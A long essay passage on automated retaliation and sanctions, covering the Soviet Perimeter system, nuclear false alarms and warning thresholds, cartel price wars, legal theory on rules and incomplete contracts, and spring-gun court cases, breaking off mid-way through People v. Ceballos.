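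### Calming the Soviet leadership

In Kubrick's film, Dr. Strangelove points out that a doomsday machine is useless if its owner keeps it secret, but the Soviets kept theirs secret. Some of the people involved have since explained that it was meant to restrain their own side. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* quotes Yarynich telling Thompson that "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, saying that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads".

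When warning sensors report incoming missiles, as they have sometimes done by mistake, a leader may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. A leader who expects to die in the attack, and who believes that nobody else can retaliate, must either launch in that time or give up the chance to respond. Perimeter lets that leader issue the preliminary command and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and the missiles stay in their silos. If it is real, the reserve post can retaliate after the leader is dead.

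Notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s, suggest that the command system did work this way. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project published the notes in 2019. According to Khromov, even when the Soviets planned to launch while an attack was still under way, the order could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on their territory. Until then, the leaders could prepare without having to make an irreversible decision.

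Barrett thinks Soviet generals may have been the most important audience for Perimeter. Planners hoped that generals who were confident they could retaliate would accept Perimeter as an alternative to striking first or launching on warning. This would explain the secrecy, since the Soviets could reassure their own generals without telling the enemy.

The evidence that the generals felt reassured is weaker. Korobushin recalled that his main objective was a control system that could launch as soon as the Soviets detected enemy launches. Surikov said that the basic Soviet position was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not trust their systems to survive an attack and respond. Belyakov wanted to tell the adversary about Perimeter, which suggests that at least one senior official was also thinking about deterrence. The testimony about calming hotheads also comes from people who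 described the system decades later and had some reason to present it as benign.

Even if the claim is true, it justifies a reliable way to retaliate, which need not be automatic. A leader who trusts the officers in the bunker has no more need to hurry than one who trusts a computer. But if the preliminary command feels like a safe alternative to launching, leaders may give it more readily, and the reserve post will then spend more time with the authority to start a nuclear war.

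### Barrett's fault tree

Barrett used a fault tree to work out how the Dead Hand could launch missiles by mistake. A fault tree starts with an accident and traces it back through the events that would have to occur first. At each branching point, either all the events below it must happen or any one of them is enough.

For a mistaken launch, all of the following must be true:

- Russia has an operational Perimeter system.
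- Russian leaders perceive a crisis with the United States and activate it.
- The system gives a false indication of an American nuclear attack.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

The false indication requires two things at about the same time, an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of command communications. In the tree, either a terrorist's nuclear bomb or a meteorite could cause the apparent explosion. Communications could fail because of a cyberattack, a crime or a technical accident. The Dead Hand network is separate from the internet, but Barrett notes that somebody could unknowingly carry a virus into it on a removable drive. A foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems this way in 2008.

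Barrett puts no numbers on the branches of the tree, but the tree's structure implies a formula. If the system exists, the expected number of mistaken launches a year is roughly *c* × *e* × *s* × *h*, where *c* is the share of the time the system is switched on, *e* is the yearly number of events near Moscow that its sensors would register as a nuclear explosion, *s* is the chance that contact with the leadership fails at the same moment, and *h* is the chance that the operator then lets the launch proceed. In a fully automatic system *h* equals 1, so the dispute about automation is about the value of *h*.

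The formula can work well for its designer in the case of meteorites. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least one kiloton of TNT, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons. Sensors can temporarily misidentify such explosions. In October 1990 American satellites registered one over the central Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to establish what it was.

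If these explosions are spread evenly over the globe, one of at least a kiloton should occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. If the communication links fail for a total of one hour a year, at times unrelated to meteorites, the chance that both happen together is about 1 in 18 million a year, even with the system always on. The main weakness of this estimate is the assumption that the two events are unrelated, since a large enough explosion could also damage the links. A trigger that required a reading from the radiation detectors would not respond to a meteorite, because meteorites give off no burst of nuclear radiation.

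If a nuclear bomb explodes in Moscow, the sensor activation and the loss of communications are certainly related, because a single bomb can cause both. In Barrett's scenario, Russia has activated the Dead Hand during a standoff with NATO, and heavy traffic and cyberattacks are already disrupting communications. Terrorists set off a nuclear weapon near Washington and another in the Moscow region two minutes later. The second blast activates the sensors and cuts the links between the bunker and headquarters. The communications test, which makes the meteorite case so improbable, therefore gives almost no protection here, and *s* may be close to 1.

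An attack by a third country, such as China, could be at least as misleading. Barrett notes that a state would be likely to attack communications at nearly the same time as it detonated its bombs, which is the pattern that the Dead Hand treats as an American strike. A third party might also be tempted to act during a crisis between Russia and the United States, when the system would be on.

The table compares these cases, assuming that Russian leaders have already activated the system.

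| Event | Signs of a nuclear explosion | Contact with leaders lost | Result of firing at the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear strike on Moscow | Yes | Yes, if it kills the leaders or cuts the links | Retaliation against the attacker |
| Terrorist nuclear bomb in Moscow | Yes | Yes, if the blast cuts the links | Wrong target |
| Third country's nuclear attack | Yes | Likely, especially if it also attacks communications | Wrong target |
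| Meteorite explosion during a communications failure | Possibly, but without nuclear radiation | Yes, by coincidence | False alarm |

Barrett wants the sensors to distinguish an American attack from all the other events. Better detectors might exclude the meteorite. They would help much less with the two wrong-target cases, because those explosions are nuclear and flash and pressure readings cannot identify who caused them.

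The officer in Barrett's bunker cannot perform it either. He has felt the blast, and his console shows that it was nuclear, that headquarters is silent and that all the conditions for a launch are met. Ordinary radio and television have gone dead too. He does not know who set off the bomb, or that another one has exploded near Washington, which would be a strong reason to doubt that the Americans were responsible. He has an hour in which he can launch, and he must decide without further information.

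Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single nuclear explosion, which they would presumably have considered an accident. But if the explosion hit Moscow, it could kill the leaders who might have held back, and the decision would pass to an officer who did not know whether there had been others.

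## Did it happen? Thresholds and false alarms

The officer in Barrett's bunker knows that a nuclear bomb has exploded, but a country that wants to respond before an explosion has to rely on weaker evidence. American warning satellites detect the infrared light of a burning missile motor, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar light. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system must be sensitive enough to detect every launch without being overwhelmed by irrelevant reports, and they called achieving this balance "a continuing problem."

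The designer of any trigger that relies on an imperfect signal must choose a threshold, the amount of evidence that sets off the sanction. A lower threshold catches more real offences but also produces more false alarms, and a higher one does the opposite. Only better evidence can reduce both missed offences and false alarms.

### What an alarm proves

How much an alarm proves depends partly on the base rate, which is how often the offence occurs at all. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. Let *b* be the chance of an attack in a given year, *d* the chance that the sensor detects an attack, and *f* the chance that it gives a false alarm in a year without one. Once the alarm has sounded:

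chance that the attack is real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, the sensor catches 99 percent of attacks, and the yearly chance of a false alarm is 1 percent. In 100,000 years there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. In the other 99,900 years it would give 999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, would be real. Even with a sensor this good, false alarms would outnumber attacks ten to one because attacks are so rare.

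A designer can instead require alarms from two sensors. If their errors are independent, both detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, and both give a false alarm in only about 10 of the quiet years. An alarm from both then means a real attack about 91 percent of the time, but the system misses one more attack in 100. American warning officers do this when they check satellite reports against radar, which detects the missile itself rather than its heat.

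The improvement depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose a shared fault, such as a bad computer that handles the data from both, makes both give a false alarm in 0.2 percent of years. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It would add about 200 false alarms to the 10 and lower the chance that an alarm is real to about 32 percent. A third sensor with the same weakness would raise that chance only to about 33 percent, because nearly all the remaining false alarms come from the shared fault.

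The example treats each year as a single test, but two unrelated false alarms would have to occur within minutes of each other to cause confusion. That is much less likely than both occurring in the same year, so shared faults would account for even more of the danger.

### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold also depends on how bad each error is. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed offence, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the chance of a real offence is *P*, imposing the sanction has an expected cost of (1 − *P*)*F*, and holding back has an expected cost of *PM*. The sanction is the better choice only if *P* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). With Bayes' rule, this becomes a test of the evidence:

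*d* / *f* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*F* / *M*)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the signal is when there is an attack than when there is none. If the two errors are equally bad, the evidence in the example must have a ratio above 999. A single sensor has a ratio of 99, two independent sensors have 9,801, and two sensors with the shared fault have about 467, so only the independent pair passes. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed attack, the ratio must be above 9,990, and even the independent pair narrowly fails.

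A speed camera can act on far weaker evidence, because speeding is common and a city can refund a fine. For nuclear retaliation, *F* is enormous. Kahn noted that retaliation cannot undo the damage, so *M* may be small once deterrence has failed.

The American warning system used several thresholds in a row. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 to evaluate signals that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. None reached a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. This follows the formula, since a needless conference call does almost no harm and each later step would do more.

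A crisis lowered these thresholds. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's finding that NORAD, the US-Canadian command that runs the warning system, in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so in a tense period, when intelligence already pointed to an attack, one sensor could be enough. If the yearly chance of attack had risen to 2 percent, an alarm from the single sensor in the example would be right about 67 percent of the time, and some lowering of the threshold would make sense. But an intelligence estimate can be wrong, as the Soviet fears of the early 1980s show. NORAD also counted an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a positive sign of attack.

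### What went wrong in practice

Three of the best-known false alarms began in the computers that handled the sensors' data, and not in the sensors.

On January 13, 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit in the Far East was demonstrating the system to a visiting Communist Party official. According to Podvig, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without notifying headquarters. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The procedure that should have kept training separate from live warning failed, so the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The command centre of the early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

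NORAD made a similar mistake on November 9, 1979, when it failed to keep data from a simulated Soviet attack out of its live computers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes the usual story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, because NORAD was using the simulation to test its computers and its commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure.

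The display also showed what Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes as the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that within minutes officers had checked the raw satellite data and the radars, found no missiles and cancelled the alert. Wright adds that they were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

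A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of June 3, 1980. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending other command posts a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no check that outgoing messages matched the data coming in, and its staff could not see what the other posts were receiving. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded that the reports were false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had different numbers.

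Former CIA director Robert Gates recounted that during one of these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 9, 1979. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., while the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time, so the calls may have come during the June alarm.

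Barrett points out that requiring satellites and radar to agree does not prevent false alarms that arise outside both systems, such as the one from the chip. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors helped only because people checked the original readings. An automated sanction that relied on NORAD's processed display would probably have fired in November 1979, while one wired directly to the satellites and radars would not have fired in either case.

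The repairs mostly dealt with the fault that had just occurred. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD set up a separate $16 million test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The facility could not prevent the chip failure seven months after that alarm. NORAD then added checks on outgoing messages and changed the format of its line tests. The bomber command also changed a rule that had required its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to check NORAD's report against the sensors first.

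Hart and Goldwater defended starting the engines as a prudent step that would help the bombers survive an attack. They noted that senior leaders would have to take many more steps before any bomber left on a nuclear mission. That argument for a low threshold leaves out how the Soviets might interpret the precaution. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and begin their own. An unnamed official could not rule out a chain reaction and said only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

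### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

Soviet warning satellites were pointed at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and clouds were less likely to interfere. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected unusually strong sunlight. The satellite's sensor picked up the reflection, and the software reported several launches that had not happened. The crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction.

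The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The visual picture from the satellite did not confirm it, the system was new and unreliable, and, as he later put it, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." In terms of Bayes' rule, the base rate was low and a real American attack was unlikely to produce the signal he saw.

Podvig considers the danger of nuclear war from the false alarm "somewhat exaggerated", although many people credit Petrov with preventing one. The system had apparently sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, so Petrov's superiors had it before they received his assessment. Podvig finds no evidence that they were preparing to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised the error without him. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have issued the preliminary command.

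Forden is more worried, and suggests that the Soviets might have launched if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles. In Podvig's account, which rests on a closer study of Soviet procedure, the main safeguard was the decision to wait for explosions. But leaders could change that policy, and they would have felt most pressure to do so in a crisis.

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It was much larger than any earlier rocket from that site. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. To them, its flight resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

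President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal that connects Russia's leaders in an emergency. Forden accepts this and writes that Russia was briefly ready to launch a full-scale attack, but that its satellites must have shown no massive strike. Podvig doubts that anyone activated the briefcase during the alarm. No disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the following day. If Podvig is right, the error may have stopped well below the president in the chain of command.

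Podvig also describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Distrust of unreliable equipment made a false alarm less dangerous, but it would also have made officers slower to believe a real one.

### From false alarms to the risk of war

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often false alarms would lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear weapons. Their model multiplies the yearly rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders and the chance that they respond by launching, then adds the results for calm periods and crises. It also includes nuclear terrorism that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

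The preprint of June 2013 gives these estimates of the yearly probability:

| Assumption | Mean | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders might launch only in a crisis | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The first median is close to the 1 in 100 that Kahn called unsatisfactory. But the estimates depend on several assumptions that the authors could not test:

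- False alarms are as common as they were in the United States from 1977 to 1983, and occur independently and at random.
- Russian equipment and procedures work roughly like American ones.
- Either country might launch before the incoming missiles land.
- A crisis most likely occurs about once in 50 years, and lasts between 13 and 30 days.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of the chance that leaders would launch once a false alarm reached them. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) uses one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which nobody launched, and gets a distribution with an average of one in three. They had no cases for a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. If Podvig is right about 1995, the Norwegian case did not involve a decision about whether to launch. If he is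 right that Soviet procedure relied on waiting for explosions, the model probably overstates the Russian share of the risk.

The authors acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model omits many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges than to any single figure. The historical record narrows the ranges very little, because 37 years without such a war, from 1975 to 2012, rule out only a yearly probability above about 8 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

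The model suggests one way to reduce false alarms without accepting more missed attacks. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, officers would have more time to check a warning before a missile could arrive. In the first version of the model, this cuts the median risk from 0.009 to 0.003 a year.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

The calculations so far use a fixed base rate of offences, but a deterrent is meant to lower it. The better a sanction deters, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If it deters every offence, every alarm is false, and the threshold rule would seem to imply that nobody should ever carry out the penalty. But if everyone knew that nobody would carry it out, the offences would return.

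In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) analysed this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. A low price may mean that another firm has secretly sold more than its share, or that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all raise output for a fixed period, starting a price war, and then go back to cooperating.

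With a well-chosen trigger price and a long enough price war, no firm gains by cheating, so none does. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough to push the price below the trigger. Every firm can work out that the others have kept to the agreement, but if firms ignored the low price, cheating would become profitable.

A simplified example, which ignores interest and considers only one year's decision, shows how large the penalty must be. Suppose a firm can make an extra $6 million by cheating for a year. The price falls below the trigger in 10 percent of years if every firm complies, and in 40 percent if one cheats. Cheating therefore adds 30 percentage points to the risk of a price war. To deter cheating, a war must cost each firm at least $6 million / 0.3, or $20 million. If a war costs a firm $2 million a month, it must last ten months. Even if no firm ever cheats, each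 loses an average of $2 million a year to price wars caused by weak demand.

If cheating brings a gain of *g*, the smallest penalty that deters it is *g* / (*d* − *f*), where *d* and *f* are the chances of a price war with and without cheating. The average yearly cost of punishing compliant firms is *f* times that penalty, or *g* / (*d*/*f* − 1), where *d*/*f* is the likelihood ratio from the threshold rule. Better evidence raises this ratio and so reduces the cost of deterrence, but only a signal that never gives a false alarm would reduce it to zero.

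Shorter price wars cost less, but a war that is too short does not deter cheating. A five-month war would halve the cost of false alarms, but the expected penalty for cheating would be only $3 million, so cheating would be profitable. A twenty-month war would cost twice as much as a ten-month one and deter no better. Forgiving half of all low prices at random has the same effect as halving the length of the war. Forgiveness helps if it depends on evidence that a cheater cannot fake, such as public figures showing that demand has fallen across the economy.

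The firms could also choose a lower trigger price. Suppose the price falls below the new trigger in 2 percent of years without cheating and 20 percent with it. The war now has to cost about $33 million and last nearly 17 months, but the average loss falls to about $0.7 million a year. Rare, long wars are cheaper here than frequent, short ones because a very low price is better evidence of cheating, though each false alarm does more harm.

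People may be less forgiving than Green and Porter's theory suggests. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* tested the theory in a laboratory experiment and found some support for it, but the players' behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones. If firms behave the same way, a single false alarm can permanently end the cooperation that the threat of a price war was supposed to protect.

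A cartel can survive a price war and start again, and its members accepted the risk when they joined. Neither is true of a nuclear war, but the arithmetic is still useful there. A penalty vastly greater than anything an attacker could gain can deter even if the attacker has only a small chance of suffering it, so a designer can set a very high threshold, accept many missed offences and still deter a rational attacker. But an attacker who knows the trigger condition can look for a form of attack it does not cover instead of relying on chance.

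## Cases the rule did not foresee

Kahn also imagined a machine with a much longer trigger condition, which he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. The five-bomb rule would deter only a direct attack on the United States, so he considered how to adapt the device to prevent aggression against other countries, and even minor provocations. The new machine's computer would be well informed about world affairs, and the United States would enact a criminal code for the Soviet Union that listed in great detail everything the Soviets must not do. If the computer detected a violation, it would blow up the world.

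Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine, and both sides to race to publish their codes first. The codes would almost certainly conflict, since paragraph one of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine. Once both machines were running, both trigger conditions would be met.

The code would be hard to write even if only one country had a machine. Suppose one article forbids Soviet soldiers to enter West Berlin. In 1960 Soviet soldiers guarded a Soviet war memorial in the city's British sector and took turns with American, British and French troops guarding the war criminals in Spandau prison. The machine would have destroyed the world over an arrangement that all four governments accepted. The code's author could exempt these guards, but would still have to think of every other exception.

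### Why the list is never complete

One difficulty is the number of possible cases. Suppose whether a soldier's entry is an offence depends on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether he is armed, has orders or has an invitation. These facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. A lawyer who decided one case a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years to decide them all. Ten more facts would raise the number of cases to over a billion and the time to about 9,000 years.

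Rules use general words because they settle many cases at once. If an article forbids only armed soldiers to enter, it settles every case in which the soldier is unarmed. But people can disagree about what a general word covers, such as whether a soldier with a ceremonial rifle is armed.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this difficulty famous with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules open texture. A better sensor would not help, because people who can see exactly what the toy car is still have to decide whether to count it as a vehicle.

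Hart thought lawmakers leave such questions open because they cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so do not know exactly what they want. The lawmakers who wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet, and were willing to keep cars out to get it. They had not considered how much quiet they would give up for a child's pleasure until a child arrived with a toy car.

Some cases never occur to the rule's author. The American computer scientist John McCarthy faced this problem when he tried to express common sense in logic that a computer could use. *Circumscription* (1980) discusses the statement that people can cross a river in a rowboat. They can do so only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. However long the list of requirements grows, a reader can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

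McCarthy proposed that the computer should assume the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. It would then conclude that a boat will get across a river, and withdraw that conclusion if it learned of a leak. This is sensible for a river crossing, because a traveller who finds a leak can usually turn back. If a trigger condition relies on the same assumption, the system will ignore any excuse nobody programmed, and the penalty may be irreversible by the time anyone learns of the excuse.

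Unforeseen cases can be ordinary. In October 1960 a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. The radar's designers knew about the moon but had not allowed for its echoes.

Aristotle described the general problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws use general terms, he wrote, but on some matters no general statement is correct in every case. He attributed this to the variety of human affairs and blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker. His remedy was equity, which means deciding the case as the lawmaker would have if he had been present. He compared equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone. Equity therefore needs someone to examine the case after it arises, and an automated sanction is imposed without one.

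### When the rule is clear and still wrong

A rule can also give a bad result when its words are clear and its author foresaw the case. A restaurant might forbid dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The rule would keep out a well-behaved guide dog but let in a customer who shouts. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer called a rule over-inclusive when it covers too much and under-inclusive when it covers too little. Nearly every rule is both, because it uses a proxy for what its author cares about.

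Lon Fuller, another American legal philosopher, had objected to Hart that even the clearest words depend on a rule's purpose for their meaning. He asked whether the park rule would forbid local patriots from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer's analysis suggests a simpler answer, that the truck is a vehicle and the rule covers too much in this case.

Schauer thought officials can have good reason to follow a rule even when it defeats its purpose. If they ignored the rule in every such case, they would in effect be applying the purpose directly, and the rule would make no difference. Accepting some bad results can make sense if the people who would otherwise decide are biased, hurried or incompetent. This is a serious argument for automation, and it resembles the worry that a president would lose his nerve after an attack. But Schauer also allowed officials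 to override a rule when the result would be bad enough, whereas an automatic device applies the rule to the guide dog and the war memorial however bad the result.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow asked when it is worth working out the details of a law beforehand. He compared a rule against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a standard against driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard forbids afterwards. A rule generally costs more to write and a standard costs more to apply, so rules make most sense for situations that come up often.

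Suppose a rule costs $500,000 to work out and $10 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $250 to apply. The rule is cheaper only if there are more than 2,000 cases. A city with a speed camera easily exceeds that number. A doomsday machine would apply its rule at most once, so on cost alone a standard would suit it far better. But a machine without judgement can apply only a rule, and its author would have to settle a vast number of cases that would never arise, at great expense.

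Kaplow's comparison also favours the machine in one way, because people can obey a law more easily if they can find out beforehand what it requires. A Soviet leader could look up whether the code forbade a particular act, but he would have to guess whether a threat to punish "serious aggression" covered it.

### Foreseeing gains instead of events

Contracts have a similar problem. Economists call a contract incomplete if it omits or is vague about something that turns out to matter. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) explains that economists usually attribute this to the difficulty of foreseeing events, the cost of writing them all down and the cost of having a court enforce the result. Much of the work on incomplete contracts is about who should have the right to decide what the contract leaves unsettled.

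Maskin and Tirole doubted that these obstacles necessarily mattered in the models economists were using. The models assume that people can calculate what they expect to gain from a contract. If so, they can write the contract in terms of those gains and fill in the physical details once they see what happens.

In their simplest example, a buyer will need one unit of a good in the future but does not yet know which good. She does know that the right one will be worth, say, $100 to her and any other will be worth nothing. Under the contract, the seller will describe a good when the time comes, and the buyer will either accept it and pay $100 or reject it and pay nothing. A seller who describes the wrong good earns nothing, so he describes the right one. The parties can divide the profit beforehand with a payment in either direction.

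The problem is harder when a court cannot tell what the options are worth to the parties. In Maskin and Tirole's solution, one party announces the available options and their value to each side, and the other party can challenge the announcement. If it does, the first party must immediately pay a large fine, and a test then shows whether the announcement was true.

Suppose a buyer says that a service is worth $60 to him when it is really worth $90. The seller challenges him by offering a choice between the service for nothing and $70 in cash. If the service were really worth $60 to him, he would take the cash. Taking the service instead exposes his lie. If he had said $120, the seller could have offered $110 in cash, and the buyer would have exposed himself by taking it. A challenger whose test fails has to pay twice the fine to a third party, so groundless challenges lose the challenger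 money. Since both parties can foresee all this, the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

Other economists mainly disputed whether the parties would stick to such a procedure. When a fine is about to go to an outsider, both parties would do better to cancel the contract and share the money. Maskin and Tirole answered that the parties could prevent this, for example with a clause that lets either one collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second contract. Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) uses a model that assumes people will renegotiate, and argues that the idea of an incomplete contract has a rigorous basis. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (2002), Maskin replied that parties who dislike risk and can foresee the probabilities of their gains and losses can do as well as if they had described every event,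 even when they can renegotiate.

Nobody can renegotiate with an automatic device, which gives it an advantage over a human contract, but in most other respects it does worse. Maskin and Tirole's procedure gets its information from the parties after the event, and it works because both of them know what happened and fear the fine. A computer that counts explosions gets no such testimony. Even if it did, a government that expected to be destroyed either way would have little reason to tell the truth. The Soviet Union would also never have agreed to the code.

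Even when penalties are small, the procedure also cannot make up for a failure to foresee signals of performance. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a worker whose widget comes out blue if he worked hard and red if he did not. The parties can agree to pay only for a blue widget if they foresee this difference. Otherwise, the procedure cannot draw out the colour later, because it draws out only facts that affect what the parties want at that point, and nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. Maskin and Tirole therefore accept that the parties must describe such signals in advance.

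Much evidence of an offence, like the colour of the widget, may make no difference to what anyone wants now. Pry marks on a door or the record of an order, for example, can still show who did wrong. A penalty for past conduct has to depend on such evidence, so the theorem fits sanctions poorly.

A designer can define a trigger condition by the harm and leave open how someone might cause it. A condition of 100,000 American deaths in one day would cover a germ attack, which the five-bomb rule misses. But it would also cover an earthquake or an accident at an American weapons plant, and the sanctions would start only after 100,000 people had died.

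### Whom spring guns hit

In lawsuits over spring guns, courts have seen the results of applying a simple trigger to a case its author did not foresee. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in their survey of the law, *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, noted that an owner who is present, unlike such a device, can distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder, give a warning, and use no more force than the intrusion calls for. They added that even a watchdog recognises a few regular visitors.

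English judges at first accepted an argument much like Alexander's fair gamble. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns, accidentally stepped on a wire and was shot. The court refused him damages because he had known of the danger. Bohlen and Burns found this hard to defend because the same judges admitted that an owner could not shoot a trespasser in person just because he had warned that he would. Bohlen and Burns added that a trespasser who hopes to avoid the wires has not consented to being shot. The decision caused such a protest that in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set spring guns with intent to kill or seriously injure, except inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

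The spring gun in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828) injured someone who was not a thief. Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set the gun there and put up no notice. Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook* recounts that a nineteen-year-old named Bird went in after an escaped peafowl, set off the gun and was severely wounded above the knee.

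The Court of Common Pleas held that Bird could recover damages. Chief Justice Best inferred from the lack of a notice that Holbrook had meant to injure trespassers, not deter them. Justice Burrough wrote that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Farrell's limit on retaliation devices resembles this maxim. Bohlen and Burns doubted that the maxim holds generally, because the law lets owners put up barbed wire that may scratch a harmless trespasser whom they could not lawfully scratch by hand.

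In the best-known American case, Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had broken into repeatedly for ten years. They boarded up the windows and posted no-trespassing signs, and in June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, came to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

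The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award. In *Katko v. Briney*, Chief Justice Moore (1971) approved the trial judge's rule that an owner may use a spring gun only against an intruder who is endangering life or committing a felony that is violent or punishable by death. Katko, who was stealing jars from an empty house, was doing none of these. A criminal court had fined him $50 for the theft, a far lighter penalty than being shot. Justice Larson, the only dissenter, thought the jury should also have decided whether the Brineys had meant to injure intruders or only to frighten them. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) goes further than the court did by making it a crime to set a spring gun anywhere if it can seriously injure a person, with no exception for violent intruders.

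Don Ceballos, the defendant in the criminal case *People v. Ceballos* (1974), lived above his garage in San Anselmo, California, and kept about $2,500 worth of property in it. After a theft and an apparent attempt at another, he aimed a pistol at the garage doors and wired it to fire if one of them opened a few inches. Two days later, while Ceballos was out, two unarmed boys came to the house. Stephen, who was sixteen, removed the lock with a crowbar, pulled at the door and was shot in the face. He later testified that he was not sure he would have stolen anything.

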